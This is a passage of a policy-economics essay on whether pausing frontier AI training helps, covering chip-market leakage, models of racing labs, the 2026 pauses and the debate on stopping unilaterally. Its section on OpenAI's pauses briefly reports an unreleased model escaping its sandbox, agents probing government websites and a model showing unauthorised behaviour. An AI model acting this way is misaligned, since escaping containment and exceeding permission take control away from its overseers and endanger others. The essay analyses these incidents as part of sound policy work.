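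A pause by all five would cover 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the operating total, but a far larger share of frontier training. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of the estimated training compute in it. The pause could thus stop much of the world's frontier training while leaving 62% of chip demand uncovered. Much of that demand comes from companies running advertising and recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller AI companies. Most of them have no plans to train a frontier model, so *f* would be low unless some saw the pause as an opportunity to do so.

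Such a pause could also lower chip prices. If all five developers split their compute as OpenAI did, they would idle about 3 million H100-equivalents. With *ε* at 0.2 and *η* at 1, releasing 30% of these would lower prices by about 7%, a small drop next to the 30% rise of early 2026. Releasing all of them would lower prices by about 23%.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. A rule covering only a few developers would then leave out much less demand.

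A government could also apply the rule to the owners of chips, who are fewer than the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If these five companies enforced the pause on everyone who used their chips, 29% of the world's AI compute would remain uncovered, close to the middle row of the table.

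How much of the remainder belongs to China depends on whether one counts smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes both and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of all sold, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. By its estimate, Chinese companies rent 1.03 million abroad, have 0.90 million from Chinese manufacturers, bought 0.46 million legally from foreign ones and obtained 0.45 million through smuggling.

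Rented compute is the most uncertain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million for the compute Chinese companies could be using remotely. ChinaTalk's middle estimate is near the bottom of that range.

Parrack's nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute gives China a similar share. So if the United States and allied democracies could cover everything except China's compute, *θ* would be between 0.10 and 0.13, near the bottom row of the table. The allies would add little frontier training, but their participation would leave fewer places to train. But much of the compute that Chinese companies rent is in Southeast Asia, which might not join the group.

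Adding China would bring nearly all current frontier training under the pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with some less capable states outside. A state far behind could still buy enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begin building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke therefore suggests a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of such a state.

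Even a small uncovered share can include many chips. A tenth of the 16 million chips operating at the end of 2025 would be 1.6 million, more than Anthropic had. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Leakage could therefore be very low while outsiders still had more than enough compute to train frontier models, if they also had the staff and knowledge. Only worldwide coverage would remove this problem, except for anyone training in secret.

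### What climate models say about larger coalitions

*Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl, 2011) uses a simple model of identical countries to show how leakage changes as more of them adopt a carbon price. Each country that adopts the price makes its own goods more expensive, so buyers turn to the countries without one, and each of those emits more. But the overall leakage rate falls, because fewer countries remain outside and more are cutting emissions.

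A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. It has ten countries with equal emissions. Each member cuts its emissions by 30%, and each outsider emits 2% more for every member. With two members, the eight outsiders each emit 4% more. Their combined increase equals 32% of one country's emissions, against cuts of 60%, so the leakage rate is 53%. With eight members, the two outsiders each emit 16% more, so the combined increase is still 32%. But the cuts are four times as large, at 240%, so the leakage rate is only 13%.

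A larger coalition does not worsen an individual outsider's position, however. Böhringer and colleagues also find that, at a fixed carbon price, enlarging the coalition does not change the ratio of an outside country's emissions to a member's, each measured relative to its starting level. In a complete training pause, members would do no frontier training, so any outsider that continued would gain on all of them. Even the last country outside would therefore have a strong reason to stay out, though it might add little to the world's training.

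Reviews of climate simulations agree that larger coalitions leak less, but they disagree widely on how much less. How the models treat fuel supply could explain part of the disagreement. Boeters and Bollen show in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures* that in most such models, fuel supply becomes less responsive to price as a large coalition makes deep cuts, so each further cut leaks more. When they hold the supply elasticity constant, leakage rates are more stable.

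The same thing might happen with chips if a broad pause left factories without enough other customers. Reducing the uncovered share from 0.75 to 0.10 lowers leakage from 43% to 9% if *ε* stays at 1, but only to 33% if *ε* also drops to 0.2.

Leakage also depends on which countries take part. Clausing et al. (2025) simulate carbon taxes on aluminium and steel in the European Union and Britain, and then add China because it dominates both industries. The United States dominates frontier AI, so a pause without it would cover very little frontier training.

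### Why a rule on chip makers covers more

A rule on chip makers would need to cover far fewer companies than a rule on AI developers, which has to cover anyone who might train a frontier model, including companies that do not yet exist. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, points out that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. If these companies sold only to data centres that accepted monitoring, the rule would apply to every buyer of new chips in any country. Export controls already use this concentration in a more limited way.

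Climate policymakers face a similar choice. Bushnell and Mansur (2011) examine whether governments should regulate polluters, carbon-rich inputs such as fuel, or consumers. Regulating AI developers resembles regulating polluters, and regulating chip makers resembles regulating fuel.

A pause on training reduces demand for chips and makes them cheaper for outsiders, while a limit on chip sales makes them more expensive, so outsiders use fewer. If a government combined the two, so that chip sales fell by the amount that paused developers released (*kF*), the price would not change and leakage through the chip market would be zero. A larger cut would make leakage negative, but would also take chips away from hospitals, scientists and everyone else who uses AI. Barnett's plan avoids a general shortage by letting chip makers continue to sell, provided the chips go to monitored data centres, which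 could keep running existing models.

Some chip makers might not be covered. In ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, Chinese manufacturers supplied about a third. A shortage of foreign chips would give them more reason to expand, but their capacity is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Barnett writes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

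Chips already sold are a harder problem, because a rule on new sales would not cover them and Barnett thinks they would be considerably more difficult to track. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, their share of it would fall to a third after one year and a ninth after two, but there would still be enough of them for many frontier training runs. Barnett also warns that governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips, in a version of the green paradox.

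## How competing companies respond when one of them pauses

Besides cheaper chips, a paused company's rivals could gain its customers, some of its researchers and a better chance of finishing first.

Customers would probably not leave a company as soon as it paused training, because it could still sell its existing models. They would leave when a rival released something clearly better, and their money would then help pay for that rival's next training run. Researchers might leave sooner, since people who joined a company to build the world's strongest model may not want to spend a year on other work. A company in third place might also decide that, with one competitor paused, a larger training run was worth the cost.

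But rivals have reasons to slow down too. They are hurrying partly because they fear the company that has just paused, and Amodei thinks such commercial pressure makes the risks of AI worse. An AI catastrophe would ruin the rivals too, and with one less competitor they could take more care. It is hard to tell by argument alone which reasons would prevail, and in 2026 several economists modeled the contest.

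### Three labs, one prize and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

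A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a lab's chance *p* of winning, so that a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab tries to maximise:

*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*)

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard from all three labs' work, and e^(−*H*) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. *T* is the month the lab finishes, and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month.

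When the three labs race, each spends half its compute on research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A lab that speeds up endangers the other two and reduces their chance of winning the prize, but it considers only its own gains and losses. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, the best share for them would be 0.06% of compute. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

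Gan also calculates what happens if only one lab cuts its research. The next table adds the leakage rates that follow from the rivals' responses.

| Research share of the lab that cuts back | Research share of each rival | Leakage rate | Risk if one lab cuts back | Risk if all three do | Part of the full risk reduction achieved by one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | −60% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
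| 5% | 44% | −27% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | −20% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one lab cuts its research by 50 percentage points, and its two rivals cut theirs by 15 points each. Because the labs have equal compute, leakage is −30/50, or −60%. Total research falls by more than half, and the rivals do none of the abandoned work. Yet the risk falls only from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

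One reason is that the rivals finish only slightly later. In the model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, and each lab's total compute doubles every six months. A rival that cuts its research share from 50% to 35% finishes in month 20 instead of month 18, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. Under Gan's probabilities, this reduces the danger from each rival by only about a tenth. If the rivals had not slowed down, the risk would have been about 61%, so their slowing down reduces it by 4 percentage points.

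The other reason is that when danger is this high, several things could each cause a catastrophe, so removing one still leaves the others. The pause achieves about 41% of the reduction in cumulative hazard that a common rule would achieve, but only 27% of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe.

Leakage is far worse when measured in time than in compute. The lab that cut back finishes 51 months late, but the first lab to finish is only two months late. Time leakage, which compares the delay achieved with the length of the pause, is therefore about 96%, while compute leakage is −60%.

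### When rivals would speed up instead

When one of three labs drops out of the race, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half. The contest becomes closer to an even match, so a month's head start improves a lab's odds more, which gives each lab a stronger reason to hurry. But because each lab is more likely to win, it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down.

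Gan finds that, after a small cut by one of *N* labs, the others slow down if:

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

With three labs, a cut by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize for winning is worth more than three times the business that every lab keeps, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that business, so the rivals ignore a small cut and slow down only after a large one.

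Under the same payoff formula, the condition is easier to meet if one lab gives up all chance of the prize. The others then slow down if Π/*B* exceeds *N*² − 3*N* + 1, which is 1 for three labs and 11 for five, roughly the number of leading American developers. So the more competitors there are, the larger the prize must be before one company's pause slows the rest. Under Gan's other assumptions, however, five labs would already be using 95% of their compute for research, the most the model allows, so they could not respond by adding more.

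These numbers come from an illustrative calibration. The 75% risk is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, while Gan assumes the size of the prize and sets the importance of arriving early so that racing labs choose a 50% research share. The result is also sensitive to small changes in incentives. When one of the three labs stops, a rival's reward for finishing a month sooner falls by only about a tenth, but this cuts its research by nearly a third. A modest gain in customers or staff could cancel the effect, and the model leaves out both, along with the released chips.

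Gan describes a related model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources and puts a larger share into speed when more developers divide the pool. This model may be closer to a pause in which rivals hire the paused company's researchers and rent its chips. The rivals would have more resources, but because fewer companies would be competing, they might put a smaller share into speed.

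### Rivals that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose their pace once and never revise it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of that maximum. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. As the gap widens beyond that point, the danger grows or stays constant. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

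A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, and if both keep pace with safety research, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research therefore do better by pacing if:

effective hazard > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The danger from racing rises over time. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under that rising danger. If racing raised profits by 10% a year and safety research advanced at half the maximum speed, pacing would be better for both companies once the effective hazard passed 5% a year.

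A firm that expects its rival to race may prefer to race too. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Of racing and lasting joint restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only restraint is when the hazard is high. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A visible pause might help in that middle range by changing those expectations, although the model does not include a mechanism for this. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour restraint.

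In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops AI at full speed until it catches up. The leader may stop and wait for it, losing its lead as Decker warned. But once the two firms are level, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research. The firm that caught up stops because a disaster would end its own profits.

This depends on both firms knowing how large the danger is. Decker thinks that for at least three years, AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone. A rival that shared this view would have little reason to stop after catching up, even if it was wrong.

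Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a rival cannot see a new capability until it is deployed. A firm can then break the pace and build a lead before its rival can respond. A longer delay between development and deployment allows a larger lead, which makes breaking the pace more tempting.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The accord is a voluntary safety commitment with no penalties and no limit on speed. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

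In Gan's model, a pause by one lab would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. More safety work would reduce the risk, but labs would partly offset the reduction by doing more research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. If labs had the same 25% safety share but followed a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%.

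Outside audits might still make pacing easier by revealing a company's undeployed capabilities, but only if rivals learned what the auditors found. The accord does not require companies to publish the results.

Gan finds one arrangement that would slow the labs without any rule on speed. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some findings, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

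### What happened when companies held back

OpenAI paused training twice in the late summer of 2026. In August it stopped its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré 2026) reported that the company was also slowing the release of new models.

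OpenAI paused training again in late September. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the decision to mounting reports of AI agents going rogue. Some agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont describes a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release Of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) describes a cancellation. A cancellation would give rivals longer to win customers than a delay would.

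These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for the others. They are poor evidence about leakage, because nobody knows what rivals would have done otherwise. Leaders of other companies had endorsed a slowdown earlier in September, and their companies signed the White House accord the day after OpenAI held back Astra. If a rival did slow down that autumn, it could have been for any of these reasons, or because the incidents themselves alarmed it. A purely precautionary pause would involve no such incidents.

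Rivals' release dates are weak evidence of how they respond to a pause, because a model released a few weeks into one was probably already in training when it began. To measure leakage, economists would need figures on the rivals' training compute, hiring and customers before and after the pause. They would also need a comparison group, such as AI companies that compete with OpenAI less directly. That comparison might still fail if all the companies bought chips in the same market, because the pause could affect the comparison group too.

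In the clearest case of a customer switching AI developers, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models. So a large customer can replace a developer that won't provide what it wants. But Anthropic had not paused training and was still selling its existing models, and the case doesn't show whether the other suppliers trained more than they otherwise would have.

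There is a little evidence that restraint can attract staff. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's account of candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had done so. After a few did, those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's recollection, and it concerns practices that a company can adopt while it continues to race. During a pause, researchers who like careful testing may still leave if they have nothing new to test.

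In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development, but warned that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay in November was short enough to be consistent with that warning.

### The dispute over stopping alone

The argument sharpened in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander published the essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which Alexander uses for the view that a company worried about AI should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its worried employees should resign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and summarises the case against SURA.

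Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, called Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen and that people should also prepare for Plan C. In Buterin's summary of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies most concerned about safety race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They use the time to make one AI system as safe as possible and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. A company that stops now gives up the lead this plan depends on.

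Like Decker's warning, this objection doesn't depend on leakage. Gan's model gives it only limited support. Suppose the lab that stops is half as dangerous as each of its two rivals, and the rivals slow down as before. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 63%, but by less than with identical labs. However, in the model the first lab to finish does nothing to protect the world from the other two. If a careful leader could provide that protection, as Plan C seems to assume, its lead would be worth much more, and stopping could make things worse.

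Decker agrees with Alexander and adds that it is too early to stop. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 model because of possible misuse. Decker now considers that decision rather silly, and pausing over today's models may look just as silly later. Decker also doubts that a pause would ever end, because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe. If that is right, the paused company would eventually lose any lead, however slowly its rivals moved. A fixed end date would make this less of a problem.

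Buterin objects that any company can use the reasoning behind Plan C, in which a company decides to speed up because it believes it is more responsible than its rivals. He thinks the plan is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance. His objection is somewhat persuasive as an argument about displacement, since a company that races to protect its lead may cause the acceleration it fears from others.

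Alexander replied that countries shouldn't give up their nuclear weapons while their enemies keep theirs, and that nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which one militia plans to overthrow a government and a second plans to do it first, arrest the other and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second militia. Alexander's comparisons assume that the dangerous thing already exists and that giving it up leaves one side exposed, whereas in Pace's both groups are still creating the danger. None of these comparisons helps estimate how far a rival would get, or how soon, if one company stopped.

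Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A may fail and people need to prepare for that. But he expects that reasonable forms of stopping alone would help even under Plan C, though with considerable uncertainty, and that people who quit while raising the alarm make a difference. He also argues that building stronger models leaves less time for safety work. If the leader's progress speeds up everyone else, the leader gains part of the lead that Plan C tries to protect by bringing the deadline for that work closer.

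Irving thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea. Irving's conditional pause would keep researchers from leaving for rivals by moving them to alignment and products, and it might also retain customers. It therefore addresses two of the main routes for leakage between companies. A single company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and then adapt it as others join.

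A company that pauses but promises to resume training if no rival follows limits how much of its lead it can lose, and gives rivals a reason to pause too. Fudenberg and Koh find that the prospect of a future race can keep firms restrained now, although the firms in their model can see each other's deployed capabilities.

Irving concedes that a conditional pause is in one respect harder to obtain than a simple one. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour, which companies seldom do. A rival might stop its largest training run but continue small experiments, or say it has stopped while keeping its best model internal. The company that paused first would have to decide whether that counts as joining the pause, while its own researchers and investors wait for the answer.

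## How far a foreign rival gets while the leading country pauses

A government can make every developer in its own country pause, but not developers abroad. Since 2023, American companies have produced every frontier model on Epoch AI's capability index, and their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese. If the United States paused alone, those rivals could continue. How soon they would take the lead depends on how much of their progress they make without relying on American work.

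### Why a follower slows down when the leader stops

A follower's own research needs chips, staff and experiments. The follower also learns from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its former employees, training on its models' outputs, or seeing that something can be done. Some followers may also steal the leader's code or weights.

This second source, diffusion, works only while the leader has something the follower lacks. If the leader halts, the follower can keep copying for a while, but less remains to copy each month. Once the follower catches up, it can advance only through its own research.

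A carbon price can cause negative leakage, a fall in emissions abroad, by spreading clean technology to other countries. A training pause can similarly slow AI development abroad, but it does so by cutting off the flow of new knowledge from the leading country.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the follower's speed as:

*a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, *a* stays the same while *δG* shrinks along with the gap. If both *a* and *δ* are constant, the follower draws level after:

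*T\** = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, making one month's progress each month, with 80% of it from diffusion and 20% from the follower's own research. Then *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 13% a month, *u* is 4, and *T\**, the time the follower takes to catch up, is about 12 months. The follower closes 2.5 months of the gap in the first three months of the halt, but only 0.7 in the last three.

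These numbers give the time leakage of a 12-month pause, which is the share of the pause that fails to delay a capability. If the follower had kept its old pace, it would have passed the leader's frozen level in month 6 and reached each later capability six months before the paused leader could, so time leakage would be 50%. With fading diffusion, the follower reaches the frozen level just as the leader restarts, so time leakage is zero.

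The follower uses as many chips as before, so leakage measured in training compute is also zero. Leakage measured in progress is −50%, because the leader gives up 12 months of progress and the follower makes 6 months' worth instead of 12.

A foreign government might respond by investing more in AI, which would raise *a*. To catch up in six months despite fading diffusion, the follower in this example would have to more than triple the speed of its own research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, that would take about ten times the compute.

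A longer pause allows some time leakage. After month 12 the follower leads, but advances at only a fifth of its old pace. If the leader paused for two years, the follower would reach a capability one month beyond the frozen level in month 17, eight months before the leader, so time leakage would be 33%. The restarted leader would still be first to reach capabilities more than three months beyond that level.

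However, the 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the American lead was 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured diffusion directly. Gan calculated the level that would make both judgements true, which is 80% for a six-month lead, 94% for four months and 58% for eight.

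### What happens in Gan's fuller simulation

Gan also simulates an 18-month takeoff period like the one in the model of three competing labs, but with two countries. The leader's compute doubles every six months, and the follower starts six months behind. The simulation gives these global probabilities of catastrophe:

| What the two countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
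| The leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research instead | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts, but two of the differences between them are still informative. Over 12 months, whether the follower joins the pause makes little difference, because a follower that carries on catches up only at the end. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. How the leader uses its idle chips matters far more than whether the follower joins, since most of the benefit comes from safety research.

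These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, for instance by building defences. If both programmes instead remain dangerous until they finish, the probability of catastrophe is 99% in a race, 94% with the unilateral pause and 79% with the two-year joint pause. The results also depend on takeoff speed. If the takeoff would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a 49% risk of catastrophe.

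The leader also accumulates chips while it pauses. Under Gan's progress formula, a leader that paused for the first 12 months would finish the takeoff period in month 23, only about five months later than without a pause, even with no work moving abroad. A full 12-month delay would put the finish in month 30. Limits on buying chips during the pause would lengthen the delay.

A follower with more compute relies less on advances spreading from the leader, so it slows less when the leader halts. If it had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. This growth in chips also makes a long joint pause fragile, because a country that secretly resumed in the second year could catch up faster than one that did so at the start.

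Some domestic safety rules increase global risk in the simulation. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a fixed level. Under this rule, the probability that the leader's own models cause a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but with a follower racing, the global probability rises from 80% to 97%. A rule requiring research to use older models, similar to Amodei's waiting period, lowers the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

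Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, and two very capable programmes then run at once. Limiting research to 5% of the leader's compute throughout, with 25% for safety, spreads out the delay and gives a global risk of 41%.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when each month carries more risk and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's result is a serious objection if the follower would keep racing, but a much weaker one if the follower would slow down too.

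### How far behind Chinese developers are

Every estimate of the catch-up time starts from the present lag, which varies considerably depending on how it is measured. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Most other measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. This is only a rough guide to China's position, because some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

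Recent Chinese releases have come closer to the best proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a proprietary model had matched its score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months recently.

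The true lag may be longer. Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. In hacking ability, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their models, comparisons of public releases understate the American lead.

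Officials and newspapers often cite the gap in performance instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models, a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index. A gap of a few points could take weeks or a year to close, so the figure is of little use for estimating the lag in time.

The next table uses Gan's formula to show how long the leader could halt before a follower that had been keeping pace drew level.

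| Lag when the leader halts | No diffusion | Diffusion supplies half of progress | Diffusion supplies 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than even the 64-day lag, so the United States could not have lost its lead because of it, whatever role diffusion played. A one-year pause would be safe in only two of the twelve cases and borderline in one other.

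### How much of China's progress comes from the United States

Chinese developers have kept up with far less compute, which suggests that they learn much from the leaders. Gan calculates that without diffusion, a follower would need half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. On Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, a leading Chinese developer has well under half. The gap can be much wider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

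If research speed scales with the square root of compute, a Chinese developer's own research would be about half as fast as the leader's on the first ratio and a third as fast on the second. To stay six months behind, it would need to get roughly a quarter to a little over half of its progress from diffusion, well below Gan's 80%. The follower in Gan's simulation does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which looks far too little for China.

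If diffusion accounts for a quarter to a half of progress, a six-month lead would last about seven to nine months. Time leakage from a 12-month pause would then be roughly 25% to 40% for capabilities just beyond the leader's frozen level. This estimate is crude because Chinese researchers may use their chips better or worse than American researchers do, and the square-root relationship is uncertain. But it suggests that a pause would slow Chinese developers noticeably, though by less than a full year.

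Evidence about distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also suggests that diffusion plays an important but limited role. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's 3.4 million together came to perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training substantially. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, the best known of the three, were too few to matter much.

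Interconnects doubts that distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, is crucial. A company has to find out which outputs help, since some models' outputs unexpectedly make the student worse. Much recent progress also comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the score each attempt gets. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a developer cannot take them from Claude. Even a company that copies freely therefore still has to pay the main cost of this training.

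Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Its evidence varies a lot between benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1, but 62% on a harder science test, against 72% for R1. If distillation were worth four times the compute, then under the square-root relationship losing it would halve a follower's research speed, which is near the top of the range above.

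Followers can also copy ideas without copying outputs. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months, some using much less training compute. Knowing that a method works saves a follower from trying many that don't, but the follower still has to work out the details and train the model, which might take another three months. American companies can also read Chinese papers and examine Chinese models' weights, so if the United States paused, it could still learn from China's continued work.

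Chinese developers have made advances of their own. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two widely noted ones: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Interconnects argues that people who stress distillation overlook the importance of training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. Chinese companies can build their own environments for the skills that popular benchmarks test. But Epoch AI notes that larger advances, including the first reasoning models and the design behind modern language models, came from OpenAI and Google.

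If the United States paused, Chinese developers would probably keep improving existing methods at a fair pace. They would be slower to find the next major method, because they would have to try more approaches that fail. *America First* likewise argues that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere, but it relies partly on one researcher's rough estimate.

Capabilities would keep spreading at first, because the paused companies would still sell access to their best models and Chinese developers could keep training on the outputs until their own models were as good. Those models might even become slightly better. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model once overtook its larger Opus model, partly by learning from it.

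Theft is a bigger problem for Gan's formula, which assumes diffusion closes the gap gradually. If a foreign government stole the best model's weights on the first day of a pause, most of the lead would disappear at once. Parrack warns that American companies are not on track to protect themselves against such a theft. A pause would give them time to do so, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time.

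### Can the United States afford to slow down?

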